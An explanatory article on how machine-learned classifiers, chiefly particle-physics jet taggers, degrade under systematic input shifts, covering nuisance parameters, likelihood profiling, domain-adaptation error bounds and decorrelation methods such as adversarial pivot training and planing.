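# Robustness of machine-learned classifiers to systematic shifts in their inputs

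## What a systematic shift is

A systematic shift is a change in the distribution of a classifier's inputs that affects all examples in a coordinated way and does not shrink as more data come in. For example, a detector that reads a little high or a hospital's new scanner can change every example slightly in the same way. A classifier is a program that sorts examples into classes, such as medical scans into healthy and diseased, or particle collisions into different physical processes. In machine learning, an algorithm fits the sorting rule to examples with known classes, and users then rely on new examples resembling the old ones.

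### The score and the training distribution

A binary classifier distinguishes two classes, signal S and background B. It maps x, everything measured on one example, to a score s(x) between 0 and 1, before any thresholding. Training adjusts the classifier to make a loss small, usually binary cross-entropy. This loss is −log s(x) for a signal example and −log(1 − s(x)) for a background example, so it is large when the classifier is confident and wrong.

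Suppose the training set holds equal numbers of both classes. Around a given x, the average loss is then proportional to

−p(x|S) log s − p(x|B) log(1 − s),

where p(x|S) and p(x|B) are the densities of signal and background examples at x. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives p(x|S)/s = p(x|B)/(1 − s), and so

s(x) = p(x|S) / (p(x|S) + p(x|B)).

The ideal score is the fraction of signal among training examples that look like x. (If the classes differ in size, the score weights each class's density by that class's share of the examples.) Both densities describe the training data, and the loss depends on no other distribution. Even unlimited examples and a perfectly flexible network would still produce the ideal score only for the training conditions.

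### Random and systematic error

A hypothetical detector measures particles of exactly 100 energy units. Individual readings scatter by 10 units, and the energy scale reads 3% high. *Statistics*, a reference text for particle physicists (Cowan and Lista, 2025), gives the standard result that the variance of an average of n readings is the variance of one reading divided by n. The scatter of the average therefore falls as one over the square root of n, to 1 unit after 100 readings and 0.1 after 10,000. But the average converges to 103, a bias of 3 units. Its mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, here 100/n + 9. From the twelfth reading on, the miscalibration contributes more to this error than the scatter does.

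As van Dyk and Lyons (2023) point out in *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination*, a systematic effect can move every repetition of an experiment in the same way, so the repetitions agree with each other and are all wrong. The spread of the readings therefore does not reveal the error.

Someone who knew that the scale read exactly 3% high could correct each reading by dividing it by 1.03. The difficulty arises when the size of the error is unknown. Barlow's *Systematic Errors* gives the example of a steel ruler calibrated at 15 °C and used in a warmer laboratory. An experimenter who recorded the temperature can correct for the ruler's expansion, but one who forgot about expansion has made a mistake. If the experimenter knows about the expansion but knows the temperature only to within a few degrees, the result has a systematic uncertainty. Most remedies for classifiers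 address this last case, where people know what may have shifted but not by how much. Shifts with no known parameter need separate treatment.

### The nuisance parameter

An unknown, z, sets the size of the shift. Statisticians call z a nuisance parameter because it affects the data but is not what one wants to learn. Each value of z gives a joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y|z), and these distributions form a family. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, state the problem in this form and add that z stays unknown when the classifier is in use. For the energy scale, z is the factor by which the detector multiplies every energy. If p₀ is the density of energies on a correct scale, the shifted density is p₀(x/z)/z.

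The nominal value, z₀, is the one the makers of the training data assumed, here 1. A classifier trained only on nominal data learns the ideal score with p(x|z₀, S) and p(x|z₀, B) in the formula. Training this way is routine at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN, according to Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson in *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (2021). Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe had already complained in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) that physicists using machine learning treated nuisance parameters as an afterthought.

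One value of z applies to the whole data set, and changing it shifts the features of each example together in a fixed pattern. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) presents 280 million simulated collisions with 28 features each, along with a program that applies shifts to them. When the program rescales the energy of one particle, it also recomputes the momentum that appears to be missing from the collision, and then every mass and angle that depends on either.

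In practice, z is often a list of nuisance parameters. Benato and colleagues use six, while *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) notes that real LHC analyses have hundreds or thousands. The variable z can also be a category, such as which simulator or hospital supplied the data. Machine-learning researchers then call each set of conditions that produces data a domain.

### How anyone knows the size of z

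The best source of information about z is a calibration measurement, in which the instrument measures something known. Repeated calibrations would scatter, and their spread lets us interpret the uncertainty on z as a frequency. Benato and colleagues describe their two energy scales by Gaussians centred on 1 with a width of 0.01, which means each scale is known to 1%. More calibration data would narrow that width. More readings from a miscalibrated detector do not change the shift, but better knowledge of z can reduce the resulting uncertainty. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of scientific measurement errors, restricts the claim that systematic errors do not shrink with more data to errors from gaps in the measurement model and in theory, which more data alone cannot close.

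For some effects no calibration exists. Nobody can calculate from first principles how quarks turn into the particles that a detector records, so physicists rely on approximate models and compare two of them, typically the programs Pythia and Herwig. They then treat the difference as one standard deviation, a convention that Ghosh and Nachman (2021) examine in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*. But the two programs are not random draws from a population of programs, and the true behavior may not be close to either of them or to any interpolation between them. The size of the uncertainty is also arbitrary. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) lists several recipes for calculating it and calls the results "ballpark estimates". If two models predict 100 and 106, the quoted uncertainty is 6 if the analyst prefers one model, 4.2 if both have equal standing,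 and 1.7 if they count as opposite extremes.

Expert judgement has a similar weakness. A theorist may say that a calculation is good to 5%, but repeating the calculation gives the same number every time, so, as Barlow observes, there is no set of outcomes in which to count how often it errs. The 5% can still express a degree of belief, but it doesn't specify which distribution describes that belief. The choice matters slightly in Barlow's example, where applying a 10% Gaussian uncertainty to a sensitivity factor or to its inverse changes a probability from 27.2% to 26.6%. A larger problem is that an interval based on guessed inputs may be labelled "68%" without containing the truth 68% of the time. *Probability and Statistics for Particle Physicists* (2014) warns that such uncertainties can spoil the meaning of confidence levels.

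### Other kinds of shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a classifier is used on. Its standard types overlap with systematic shifts, which people also confuse with noise and attacks.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic shift | The inputs of all examples, through a shared unknown z | The value of z across the data set | An energy scale that reads 3% high |
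| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The chance of each label, given the input | A clinic whose patients are older, with age among the inputs |
| Label shift | How common the classes are | The inputs within each class | A flu test during an epidemic |
| Concept shift | The chance of each label, given the input | Often the inputs themselves | Readers start to welcome newsletters they used to report as spam |
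| Random input noise | Each input, independently | The distribution of the noise | Electronic noise in single pixels |
| Deliberate attack | Each input, by a change chosen to cause an error | The true label | An image altered to evade a filter |

A systematic shift is defined by what causes the change, whereas covariate, label and concept shift are defined by which part of the joint distribution changes. A systematic shift can alter several parts at once. For example, if a change in the energy scale raises every reading by 3% in both classes, a reading of 103 has the same odds of being signal as a reading of 100 had before. Both the distribution of inputs and the probability of each label given the input have changed, so this is not a pure covariate shift.

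A miscalibrated detector changes every example in a way determined by a few numbers. Independent noise varies from one example to the next, so its effect on an average shrinks as the sample grows. It can still make the classes harder to distinguish, and if its strength is an unknown constant, that strength is a nuisance parameter. An attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input based on the classifier.

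A change in the overall background level in the data set of Benato and colleagues fits two rows of the table. It is a label shift because it multiplies the amount of background by a common factor and leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged. It is also a systematic shift because one unknown constant applies to the whole data set. The assumed uncertainty is only 0.1%, but each simulated experiment contains on average about 1.05 million background collisions and 1,015 signal collisions. A 0.1% change therefore adds or removes about 1,050 background collisions, which is more than the entire expected signal.

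### From scores to a measurement

The signal collisions produce a Higgs boson, which then decays into two tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. Physicists can't label real collisions one by one, so they train the classifier on simulated collisions, whose labels are known, and then apply it to real ones. They want to measure the total amount of signal, which they express as the signal strength μ. This is the observed amount divided by the amount that theory predicts, so μ = 1 means agreement with theory.

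To estimate μ, they sort the scores into a histogram. Bin j contains Nⱼ observed collisions, and the simulation with μ = 1 predicts Sⱼ(z) signal collisions and Bⱼ(z) background collisions in that bin. These predictions depend on z partly because a shift changes which collisions enter the analysis. In the data that Ghosh and colleagues used, 719,349 simulated collisions pass a minimum-energy requirement at the nominal scale, but only 618,906 pass when the scale is 10% lower.

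The expected count in a bin is μSⱼ(z) + Bⱼ(z), and real counts fluctuate around it according to the Poisson distribution. The likelihood L(μ, z) is the probability of the observed counts for given values of μ and z, multiplied by a Gaussian factor for the calibration, whose uncertainty is σ. Fitting means minimising, up to a constant,

−log L(μ, z) = Σⱼ [μSⱼ(z) + Bⱼ(z) − Nⱼ log(μSⱼ(z) + Bⱼ(z))] + (z − z₀)²/(2σ²).

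The last term makes values of z far from the calibrated one expensive.

Since z is not itself of interest, the next step is profiling. For each candidate μ, the fit keeps only the best value of z, which gives Lₚ(μ) = max over z of L(μ, z). In large samples, the values of μ for which −log Lₚ lies within one half of its minimum form a 68% interval. Van Dyk and Lyons illustrate the role of the calibration by fitting a straight line to three points that lie close together, where the slope is the quantity of interest and the intercept is the nuisance parameter. A steeper line with a lower intercept fits almost as well, so the three points alone determine the slope poorly. Adding a separate measurement of the intercept tightens the fit and, in their example, changes the slope from negative to positive.

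The same trade-off occurs between μ and z. Extra events in the signal-rich bins may come from more signal or from a different energy scale, so the interval has to be wide enough to cover both. Bins with almost no signal depend on z and hardly at all on μ, so the collision data can constrain the nuisance parameter z as well.

A method's coverage is how often its stated intervals contain the true value. *Confidence Limits* (Cowan, 2025) gives a frequentist account in which a 68% interval consists of the values that a test at the 32% level does not reject, so in repeated experiments it should miss the true value no more than 32% of the time. Physicists check this by simulating many experiments with a known μ and counting how often the interval contains it.

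### Three measures of robustness

The most direct measure is accuracy at each z. The tester simulates test sets at many values of z and plots the share of correct answers, or another measure of class separation, against z. A second measure, worst accuracy over z, is the lowest point of that curve. It requires no assumption about which values of z are likely, but it depends on the range the tester allows. The third measure is the width and coverage of the final interval for μ, which have to be judged together. In the competition that Benato and colleagues ran, μ lay between 0.1 and 3, so a contestant who always answered "0.1 to 3" would have had perfect coverage but an interval too wide to be useful. Their scoring rule rewarded narrow intervals and penalised coverage that strayed from 68.27%, more steeply when it was too low than when it was too high.

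Some studies also look at how stable the classifier's score is. *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) recomputed a classifier's score distributions at 11,849 combinations of three nuisance parameters, with energy scales from 0.96 to 1.04, and found that the distributions varied little. Stability alone is weak evidence of quality, since a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every input is also stable.

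The three measures can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier is 95% accurate at the nominal value and 85% at the ends of the range, and another is 90% accurate everywhere. The second has the higher worst-case accuracy, but a user with a good calibration would still choose the first. The interval can disagree with both accuracy measures. If a shift raises every score by 0.1, accuracy at a fixed threshold may fall sharply, while a fit whose predicted histograms move with z loses little precision. The reverse happens when signal is rare. With a thousand background events for every signal event, a shift that moves 0.1% of the background into the signal-rich bins lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but it adds as many background events to those bins as there are signal events in the whole sample.

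## Why a shift lowers performance

A shift can harm the user of a classifier in three ways. The decision rule may no longer be the best one, estimates made from the classifier's scores may become biased or less precise, and its confidence values may become wrong. These harms often occur together but require different fixes.

### The two-feature example

Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two features, x₁ and x₂. Within each class, the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The mean of x₁ is y + δ and the mean of x₂ is y, as if the features were readings from two sensors, the first of which has drifted by δ. The nuisance parameter is δ, and its nominal value is 0.

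A classifier trained on unlimited data at δ = 0 learns the score

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x₁ + x₂))),

which weighs both features equally. It predicts +1 whenever x₁ + x₂ > 0. Within each class the sum x₁ + x₂ is Gaussian with mean 2y + δ and variance 2, so the error rate is

½ Φ(−(2 + δ)/√2) + ½ Φ(−(2 − δ)/√2),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The two terms are the contributions of class +1 and class −1.

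| Shift δ | Error on class +1 | Error on class −1 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 24.0% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 50.0% | 25.1% |

The drift pushes every example towards the +1 side. Mistakes on class +1 nearly vanish, but mistakes on class −1 grow much faster.

The shift destroys no information, because someone who knew δ could subtract it from x₁ and restore the nominal distribution and the 7.9% error. The shift also leaves the ranking of examples unchanged. At every δ, a random +1 example scores higher than a random −1 example 97.7% of the time. This probability is the AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, and it does not depend on any threshold.

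Other shifts worsen the classifier's ranking of examples. Ghosh and colleagues used a different pair of Gaussian features, in which the nuisance parameter rotates the class means around the origin. A classifier trained at 45 degrees had an AUC of 0.978 at that angle but only 0.924 at 90 degrees. Moving the threshold cannot fix this because the classifier gives the features the wrong weights for 90 degrees, but a classifier with the right weights reaches 0.978 again. By contrast, if the sensor behind x₁ had become noisier instead of drifting, no correction could recover all of the lost accuracy.

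### Three separate harms

All three harms occur in the example at δ = 1. The rule misclassifies 12.8% of inputs, while the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1 would misclassify 7.9%.

Suppose a user wants to estimate the share of examples that belong to class +1. The user counts the +1 predictions and corrects the count with the error rates measured at δ = 0. The classifier predicts +1 for 61.1% of the examples, so the corrected estimate is (61.1 − 7.9)/(92.1 − 7.9), or 63%, while the true share is 50%.

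The classifier's confidence scores are also wrong. An example with x₁ + x₂ = 1 gets a score of 0.88, although it is equally likely to come from either class. Averaged over all examples, the scores imply an error rate of 8.6%.

A simpler classifier shows that each harm can occur alone. Suppose inputs come in only two kinds, A and B, which are equally common in training. Positives make up 90% of the A inputs and 10% of the B inputs. The classifier gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.1, and it classifies A as positive.

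- Only the estimate goes wrong if A inputs come to make up 70% of the data while the chance of each label given the input stays the same. Calling A positive is still best and both scores are still right. The true share of positives is now 66%, but a count corrected with the old error rates gives 75%.
- Only the confidence goes wrong if positives become more common, 60% instead of 50%, while the inputs within each class stay the same. The corrected count gives the right share and the rule is still best. But the chance that an A input is positive is now 93%, and for B it is 14%.
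- Only the rule goes wrong if a new scanner starts to show a mark that separates the positive A inputs from the negative ones. The classifier ignores the mark, so its scores and counts remain as good as before, but a better rule now exists.

Particle physics has similar cases. A tagger is a classifier that identifies what kind of particle started a jet, a narrow spray of particles in a detector. *Taming modeling uncertainties with Mass Unspecific Supervised Tagging* (2022) compares taggers trained on the simulators Pythia and Herwig. The two taggers did nearly equally well on the same simulated jets, especially jets from W bosons, so the choice of training simulator hardly affected the quality of the learned rule. But the performance of both taggers depended on which simulator had made the jets they were tested on, so a measurement that assumed the wrong simulator's error rates would be biased.

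Physicists often correct their estimate of a tagger's efficiency without changing the tagger. They measure the efficiency on real collisions and compare it with the simulated efficiency, which gives a correction called a scale factor. As the ATLAS Collaboration (2024) notes in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, this correction accounts for the difference but does not recover the lost performance. The scale factor's uncertainty also enters the final measurement.

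Image classifiers are often poorly calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, describe modern networks as overconfident even on ordinary test data and much more so after a shift. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on 11 image datasets, after recalibrating each network on data from its training domain. Average confidence still exceeded accuracy in about 88% of cases, by about 12 percentage points on average in those cases. These figures exclude networks trained to make the domains indistinguishable, which were overconfident even more often. A user who has no labels from the new domain therefore cannot rely on confidence scores to detect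 a drop in accuracy.

### What theory guarantees

The simplest guarantee uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event under two distributions. A fixed classifier's error rate is the probability of one event, a wrong prediction, so a shift cannot change it by more than the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of inputs and labels.

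In the two-feature example, this distance is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. At δ = 1, the guarantee allows the error to rise by up to 38 percentage points, and the actual rise is 5. At δ = 2, the limit is 68 points and the actual rise is 17. The guarantee is loose because it covers every event, including ones irrelevant to the classifier. At δ = 1, the event whose probability changes most is "x₁ lies more than 0.5 above y", which goes from 31% to 69%. The distance also grows as more features shift. If 25 independent features each shift by 0.4 standard deviations, it reaches 68 points.

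Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, narrowed the set of events. They consider a class H of possible classifiers, such as all straight-line boundaries, and count only the events on which two members of H disagree. Call the training domain the source and the new domain the target. With probability at least 1 − η, every classifier h in H satisfies

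target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½D + 4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/η))/m] + λ.

Two classifiers in H may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. D is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs in H, estimated here from m unlabelled examples of each domain. The square root allows for sampling error in that estimate. V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and source data alone cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier.

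To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the target, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½D higher in the target than in the source. In the source, it is at most the sum of their error rates, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

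The bound is too loose to be useful in the two-feature example at δ = 1, with straight-line boundaries and unlimited data. The source error is 7.9%. The term ½D is at least 31 points, since the shift raises the probability of the region x₁ − 0.55x₂ > 0.5 by that much. The best single line for both domains has an error of about 9% in each, so λ is about 18 points. The bound on the target error is therefore at least 57%, which is higher than the 50% error of a coin flip, while the actual error is 12.8%.

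With finite data the bound is even looser. For straight lines in a plane, which have a VC dimension of 3, the sampling term adds 32 points with 10,000 unlabelled examples per domain and η = 0.05. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, reducing this term to 10 points would take about 80 billion examples per domain.

The other terms are hard to obtain. Computing λ requires target labels, which the user lacks. Computing D requires a search over all pairs of classifiers, which is infeasible for neural networks, and an incomplete search can only underestimate it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this type almost always contain the same components. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 such bounds and found that none of the original papers had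 computed its full bound. They then computed four bounds on digit images and X-rays, under assumptions chosen to be favourable. All four allowed error rates above 100%. Some became informative after the researchers used part of the training data to choose a reference network and made the bound depend on how far the weights moved from that network's during further training.

Rosenfeld and Garg obtained more useful numbers by bounding the error of one given classifier instead of every classifier in H. They train a second network, the critic, to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data. The bound is the sum of the classifier's source error, the increase in its disagreement with the critic from source to target, and a sampling term. It assumes that the classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases by no more than its disagreement with the critic.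 Their tests, as reported here, again leave out networks trained to make the domains indistinguishable. One version of the bound held in 99% of the remaining cases and differed from the true error by 15 points on average.

The weak point is the search for the critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, the loss used to train the critic can miss the largest disagreement even with unlimited data. The bound is then too low and may be false. Their replacement loss found a larger disagreement than the original loss in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. But when they required very reliable bounds, both losses produced bounds that failed more often than they should have.

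### Are more expressive classifiers more fragile?

None of these bounds identifies the classifier that a given shift will harm most. Physicists often expect it to be the most expressive one, meaning the one that can represent the most complicated functions. Their argument has three premises: expressive classifiers perform better because they use fine patterns in the data, simulations reproduce fine patterns less accurately than coarse ones, and the classifier relies on those patterns heavily enough for the inaccuracy to matter. Ghosh and colleagues argue cautiously that subtle patterns "may not be well-modeled" by the training simulations. Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, makes the stronger claim that more powerful models' predictions are more fragile when the training data and the real data differ.

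The best evidence that more powerful classifiers can be more sensitive to shifts comes from particle jets. The ATLAS Collaboration trained six taggers to recognise jets from top quarks, then varied the simulated detector response and the physics models within their uncertainties. With thresholds set to keep half of the top-quark jets, the most powerful tagger, ParticleNet, let through one background jet in 156, while a baseline network that used 15 summary quantities let through one in 47. Among the taggers that used individual particles, the more powerful ones generally had larger uncertainties, mostly from the models of how quarks and gluons turn into jets. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* that networks were more sensitive than simple cuts to variations within the experimental uncertainties.

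Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025) followed the effect through to a measurement in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*. They trained a large and a small network on Pythia jets and used them to estimate the fraction of quark jets in a mixed sample. On Pythia samples both were accurate. On Herwig samples both were far off, and the large network was worse:

| Network | True fraction | Estimate on Herwig jets | After correcting for the simulator |
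|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.50 | 0.296 ± 0.007 | 0.529 ± 0.006 |
| Small | 0.50 | 0.336 ± 0.016 | 0.478 ± 0.017 |
| Large | 0.25 | 0.125 ± 0.005 | 0.305 ± 0.006 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.157 ± 0.014 | 0.268 ± 0.013 |

Gambhir and colleagues call the small network unbiased after the correction and the large one biased. At a true fraction of 0.50, this distinction depends largely on the error bars, because the estimates are off by similar amounts: 0.022 for the small network and 0.029 for the large one. The difference is clearer at 0.25, where the small network is off by 0.018 and the large one by 0.055.

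The number of parameters does not explain these results. In the ATLAS study, the energy flow network had about 959,000 parameters and ParticleNet about 765,000, yet ParticleNet was much more sensitive to the variations. The energy flow network gives low-momentum particles little influence on its output, which makes it less accurate but more stable. ResNet 50, a network designed for images, had the most parameters, the worst accuracy and large uncertainties.

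A tagger's resilience probably depends more on which information it uses than on whether it is a neural network. *Looking inside jets* (2019) describes the same trade-off in taggers without neural networks, where removing low-energy particles at wide angles from the jets lowers performance and raises resilience. In *Quarks and gluons in the Lund plane* (2021), theory-derived and deep-learning taggers show similar trade-offs. A neural network may be fragile mainly because it can use patterns that a simpler method leaves out.

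A classifier can still perform well after a large drop. ParticleNet would have to lose about 70% of its background rejection to fall to the baseline's nominal rejection. Across natural shifts in image data, models with higher ordinary accuracy usually have higher shifted accuracy too. Results from Hendrycks and colleagues on artificially corrupted images are more mixed. With standard training, a plain convolutional network had an error of 30.8% on a corrupted ten-class dataset, and two larger and more modern designs had errors of 26.9% and 27.5%. But a third modern design did no better than the plain network on that dataset and did worse on a corrupted 100-class dataset.

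The case for a simpler model is strongest for measurements that rely on a simulator's fine details. An unknown drop in a classifier's performance makes the result of such a measurement more uncertain, even if that classifier remains the most accurate. Someone who only needs correct labels has less reason to prefer the simpler model.

### Why more data does not help

More training data from the same source would not reduce the two-feature classifier's 12.8% error at δ = 1, because that error was calculated for an unlimited supply of such data. A classifier trained on a small sample would also have slightly wrong weights, and more data would correct only those. General bounds on the target error have the same structure. One such bound, in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), is the sum of the best achievable source error, a sampling term, a term for changes in the labelling rule, and the total variation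 distance between the source and target input distributions. Only the sampling term shrinks as the source sample grows.

A larger test sample does not help either. More source examples only make the irrelevant figure of 7.9% more precise, while more target examples can narrow the error bar around a wrong estimate, as with the miscalibrated detector. With 10,000 target examples, the estimated share of class +1 is 63% with a standard error of 0.6 points, although the true share is 50%.

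Another way to use the target sample is to estimate δ and subtract it from x₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ has mean δ in both classes, so its average over 10,000 unlabelled examples gives δ to within about 0.014. But this correction works only if the user already knows that x₁ is the feature that drifted. If x₂ had drifted down by 1 instead, the average difference would be the same, and subtracting 1 from x₁ would raise the error from 12.8% to 25.1%.

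## Making the output independent of the shift

Decorrelation requires a way to simulate a shift, but the size of the shift can be unknown. The training set contains examples simulated at many values of z, and training penalises the classifier if its score distribution changes with z.

### The pivot condition

Let f(X) be the score of a random example X. Louppe and colleagues require that

p(f(X) = s | z) = p(f(X) = s | z′)

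for every score s and every two values z and z′ of the nuisance parameter. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a pivot. The score is then independent of z, so the same share of examples passes any given threshold whatever the size of the shift.

This condition pools the classes. Its class-conditional form applies within a class y:

p(f(X) = s | z, y) = p(f(X) = s | z′, y).

Physicists often impose independence from the shift on the background alone, because a search for a new particle depends above all on knowing how much background passes the threshold.

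If the class-conditional form holds in every class and the class proportions do not depend on z, the pooled form holds too. If the proportions do depend on z, the two forms conflict. For example, a perfect classifier outputs 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative. If a change in z raises the share of positives from 50% to 70%, the classifier's pooled score distribution changes, but its distribution within each class does not. The pooled form would therefore rule out a perfect classifier.

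*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested this conflict with a demographic group in place of z. Under pooled training, the groups' rates of positive predictions differed by 0.02 when positives were equally common in both groups. The gap grew to 0.19 when positives became more common in one group, with the inputs within each class unchanged. Class-conditional independence held under the same change. None of the methods achieved exact independence, since a separate classifier could still recover some information about the group, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58 for the best methods (0.5 is chance).

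### Equal accuracy and invariant risk minimisation

Equal accuracy at every z is a weaker requirement than the class-conditional pivot condition. Suppose signal and background are equally common, and a classifier misclassifies 10% of each at one value of z, but 2% of the signal and 18% of the background at another. Its accuracy is 90% at both values, but nearly twice as much background passes the threshold at the second, which would bias a measurement that subtracts the expected background.

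*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) aims to learn a representation Φ(x), a set of features computed from the input, on which the same classifier is optimal in every domain. With cross-entropy loss, this means that the expected label E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every domain, for every value h that occurs in all of them. This differs from the pivot condition, which requires the distribution of scores to be the same in every domain.

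The earlier classifier for inputs A and B shows how the conditions differ. When only the share of A inputs grew, each score still matched the chance of a positive, so the invariant-risk condition held. The pivot condition failed because high scores became more frequent. When only the share of positives grew, the class-conditional pivot condition held, but the invariant-risk condition failed because the scores no longer matched the chance of a positive.

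Research on fairness draws the same distinctions, with groups of people in place of domains. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) matches pooled independence with demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions), class-conditional independence with equal opportunity (equal error rates within a class), and invariant risk minimisation with calibration in every group. It also notes that calibration in every group is often incompatible with demographic parity. The criteria can coincide in simple problems. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) analyses a model in which one feature's relation to the label changes between domains, and several of the criteria then reduce to giving that feature no weight.

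A classifier that nearly meets the invariant-risk condition may still not be robust to shift. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a classifier that matches the ideal invariant one on almost all training inputs and incurs almost no penalty during training. On test data far enough from the training domains, this classifier behaves on almost all inputs like one trained without any protection against shift.

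### A second network that predicts the shift

Louppe and colleagues enforce the pivot condition with two networks. The classifier f turns an input x into a score s. The adversary r receives only s and outputs a probability distribution r(z|s) over the nuisance parameter z. For a continuous z, this can be a sum of Gaussians whose means, widths and weights the adversary sets. If the scores do not depend on z, the adversary can do no better than return the prior, the distribution from which the training values of z came. Any dependence allows it to predict z better than the prior does.

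The classifier has the usual cross-entropy loss L_f. The adversary's loss L_r is the average of −log r(z|s) at the true z. Together they give the objective

E = L_f − λL_r,

which the classifier's training minimises and the adversary's training maximises. The constant λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with the λ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Training alternates between two steps:

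1. Hold the classifier fixed and update the adversary K times, on a new batch of examples each time, to lower L_r.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and update the classifier once to lower L_f − λL_r.

For the class-conditional version, the adversary's loss includes only examples of the chosen class.

The proof that this works starts from the best possible adversary, with λ = 1. For a given classifier, that adversary outputs the true distribution of z given s. Its loss is then the conditional entropy H(Z|s), the uncertainty about z that remains once the score is known. The classifier's objective becomes L_f − H(Z|s). The first term cannot fall below H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the input, and only an optimal classifier reaches that value. The second entropy cannot exceed H(Z), and it equals H(Z) only if the score is independent of z. Therefore

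L_f − H(Z|s) ≥ H(Y|X) − H(Z),

with equality only for a classifier that is both optimal and a pivot. If such a classifier exists, the minimum of the objective selects it.

"Optimal" here means the best average performance over the prior for a user who does not know z, not necessarily the best at each z. The proof also assumes unlimited flexibility in both networks, and Louppe and colleagues leave open whether the alternating updates converge when K is finite.

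Often no classifier is both optimal and a pivot, because the best decision boundary depends on z. The choice of λ then matters. With an ideal adversary, minimising the objective is the same as minimising L_f + λ[H(Z) − H(Z|s)], where the bracketed term is the mutual information between the score and z. The weight λ therefore sets how much extra classification loss is acceptable for each unit of mutual information removed, so a larger λ favours independence over accuracy.

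Louppe and colleagues use a toy example with two Gaussian features. One class has its mean at (0, 0) and a correlation of −0.5 between the features, while the other has its mean at (1, 1 + z) and no correlation, with z drawn from a standard Gaussian. The score distributions at z = −1, 0 and 1 differed greatly after ordinary training on data with varying z, but nearly coincided after training against the adversary, because the decision boundary had become almost vertical and so depended much less on the second feature, which z shifts. The adversary's loss approached 1.419, the entropy of a standard Gaussian and thus the loss of an adversary with no information about z. The combined objective stayed above its theoretical minimum, so making the output independent of z reduced accuracy to some extent.

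In the particle-physics test, the classifier distinguished jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets. The nuisance was pileup, the simultaneous extra proton collisions that add stray particles to a jet. The test used an extreme version with two settings, no pileup or an average of 50 extra collisions, and applied the penalty only to the background. The measure of performance was the approximate median significance, roughly the number of standard deviations by which the signal should stand out from the background once systematic uncertainty is included. The test assumed 1,000 background events and 100 signal events before any threshold on the classifier's output.

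Without the adversary, the significance peaked at about 7, whether the training data came from the no-pileup setting alone or from both settings. With λ = 10, it peaked at about 7.8. The improvement therefore came from the penalty, not from more varied training data. At λ = 500, the peak fell again because the classifier had lost too much accuracy. Neither the classifier's loss nor the adversary's loss shows which λ gives the best compromise, so a user has to choose λ by its effect on the final measurement.

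### Alternatives without a second network

Adversarial training is slow and unstable because it looks for a saddle point of the loss, which one network's updates lower and the other's raise. Physicists have developed simpler methods, mostly to make jet classifiers independent of the jet's mass m. In a typical search, a new particle would appear as a bump in the mass distribution, and physicists estimate the background under the bump from neighbouring masses. A classifier that favours the expected mass selects background jets near that mass, which creates a false bump. Unlike a nuisance parameter z, m is a measured property of each jet, but most of the methods also work with z.

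Planing, the simplest of these methods, gives each training example the weight

w = C / p(m | class),

where C is a constant. In the weighted sample both classes have the same flat mass distribution, so mass alone no longer helps to tell them apart. The weights multiply the terms of the ordinary loss, and testing uses no weights. Planing began as a way to find out which variables a network relies on, in *What is the Machine Learning?* (2017), which also notes that it becomes harder to apply to many variables at once.

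Planing does not guarantee independence, since the score can still vary with the mass through other inputs. It also offers little protection against a true nuisance parameter. If the simulation draws z from the same distribution for signal and background, the weights are the same function of z in both classes and change only the mix of shifts in the training data.

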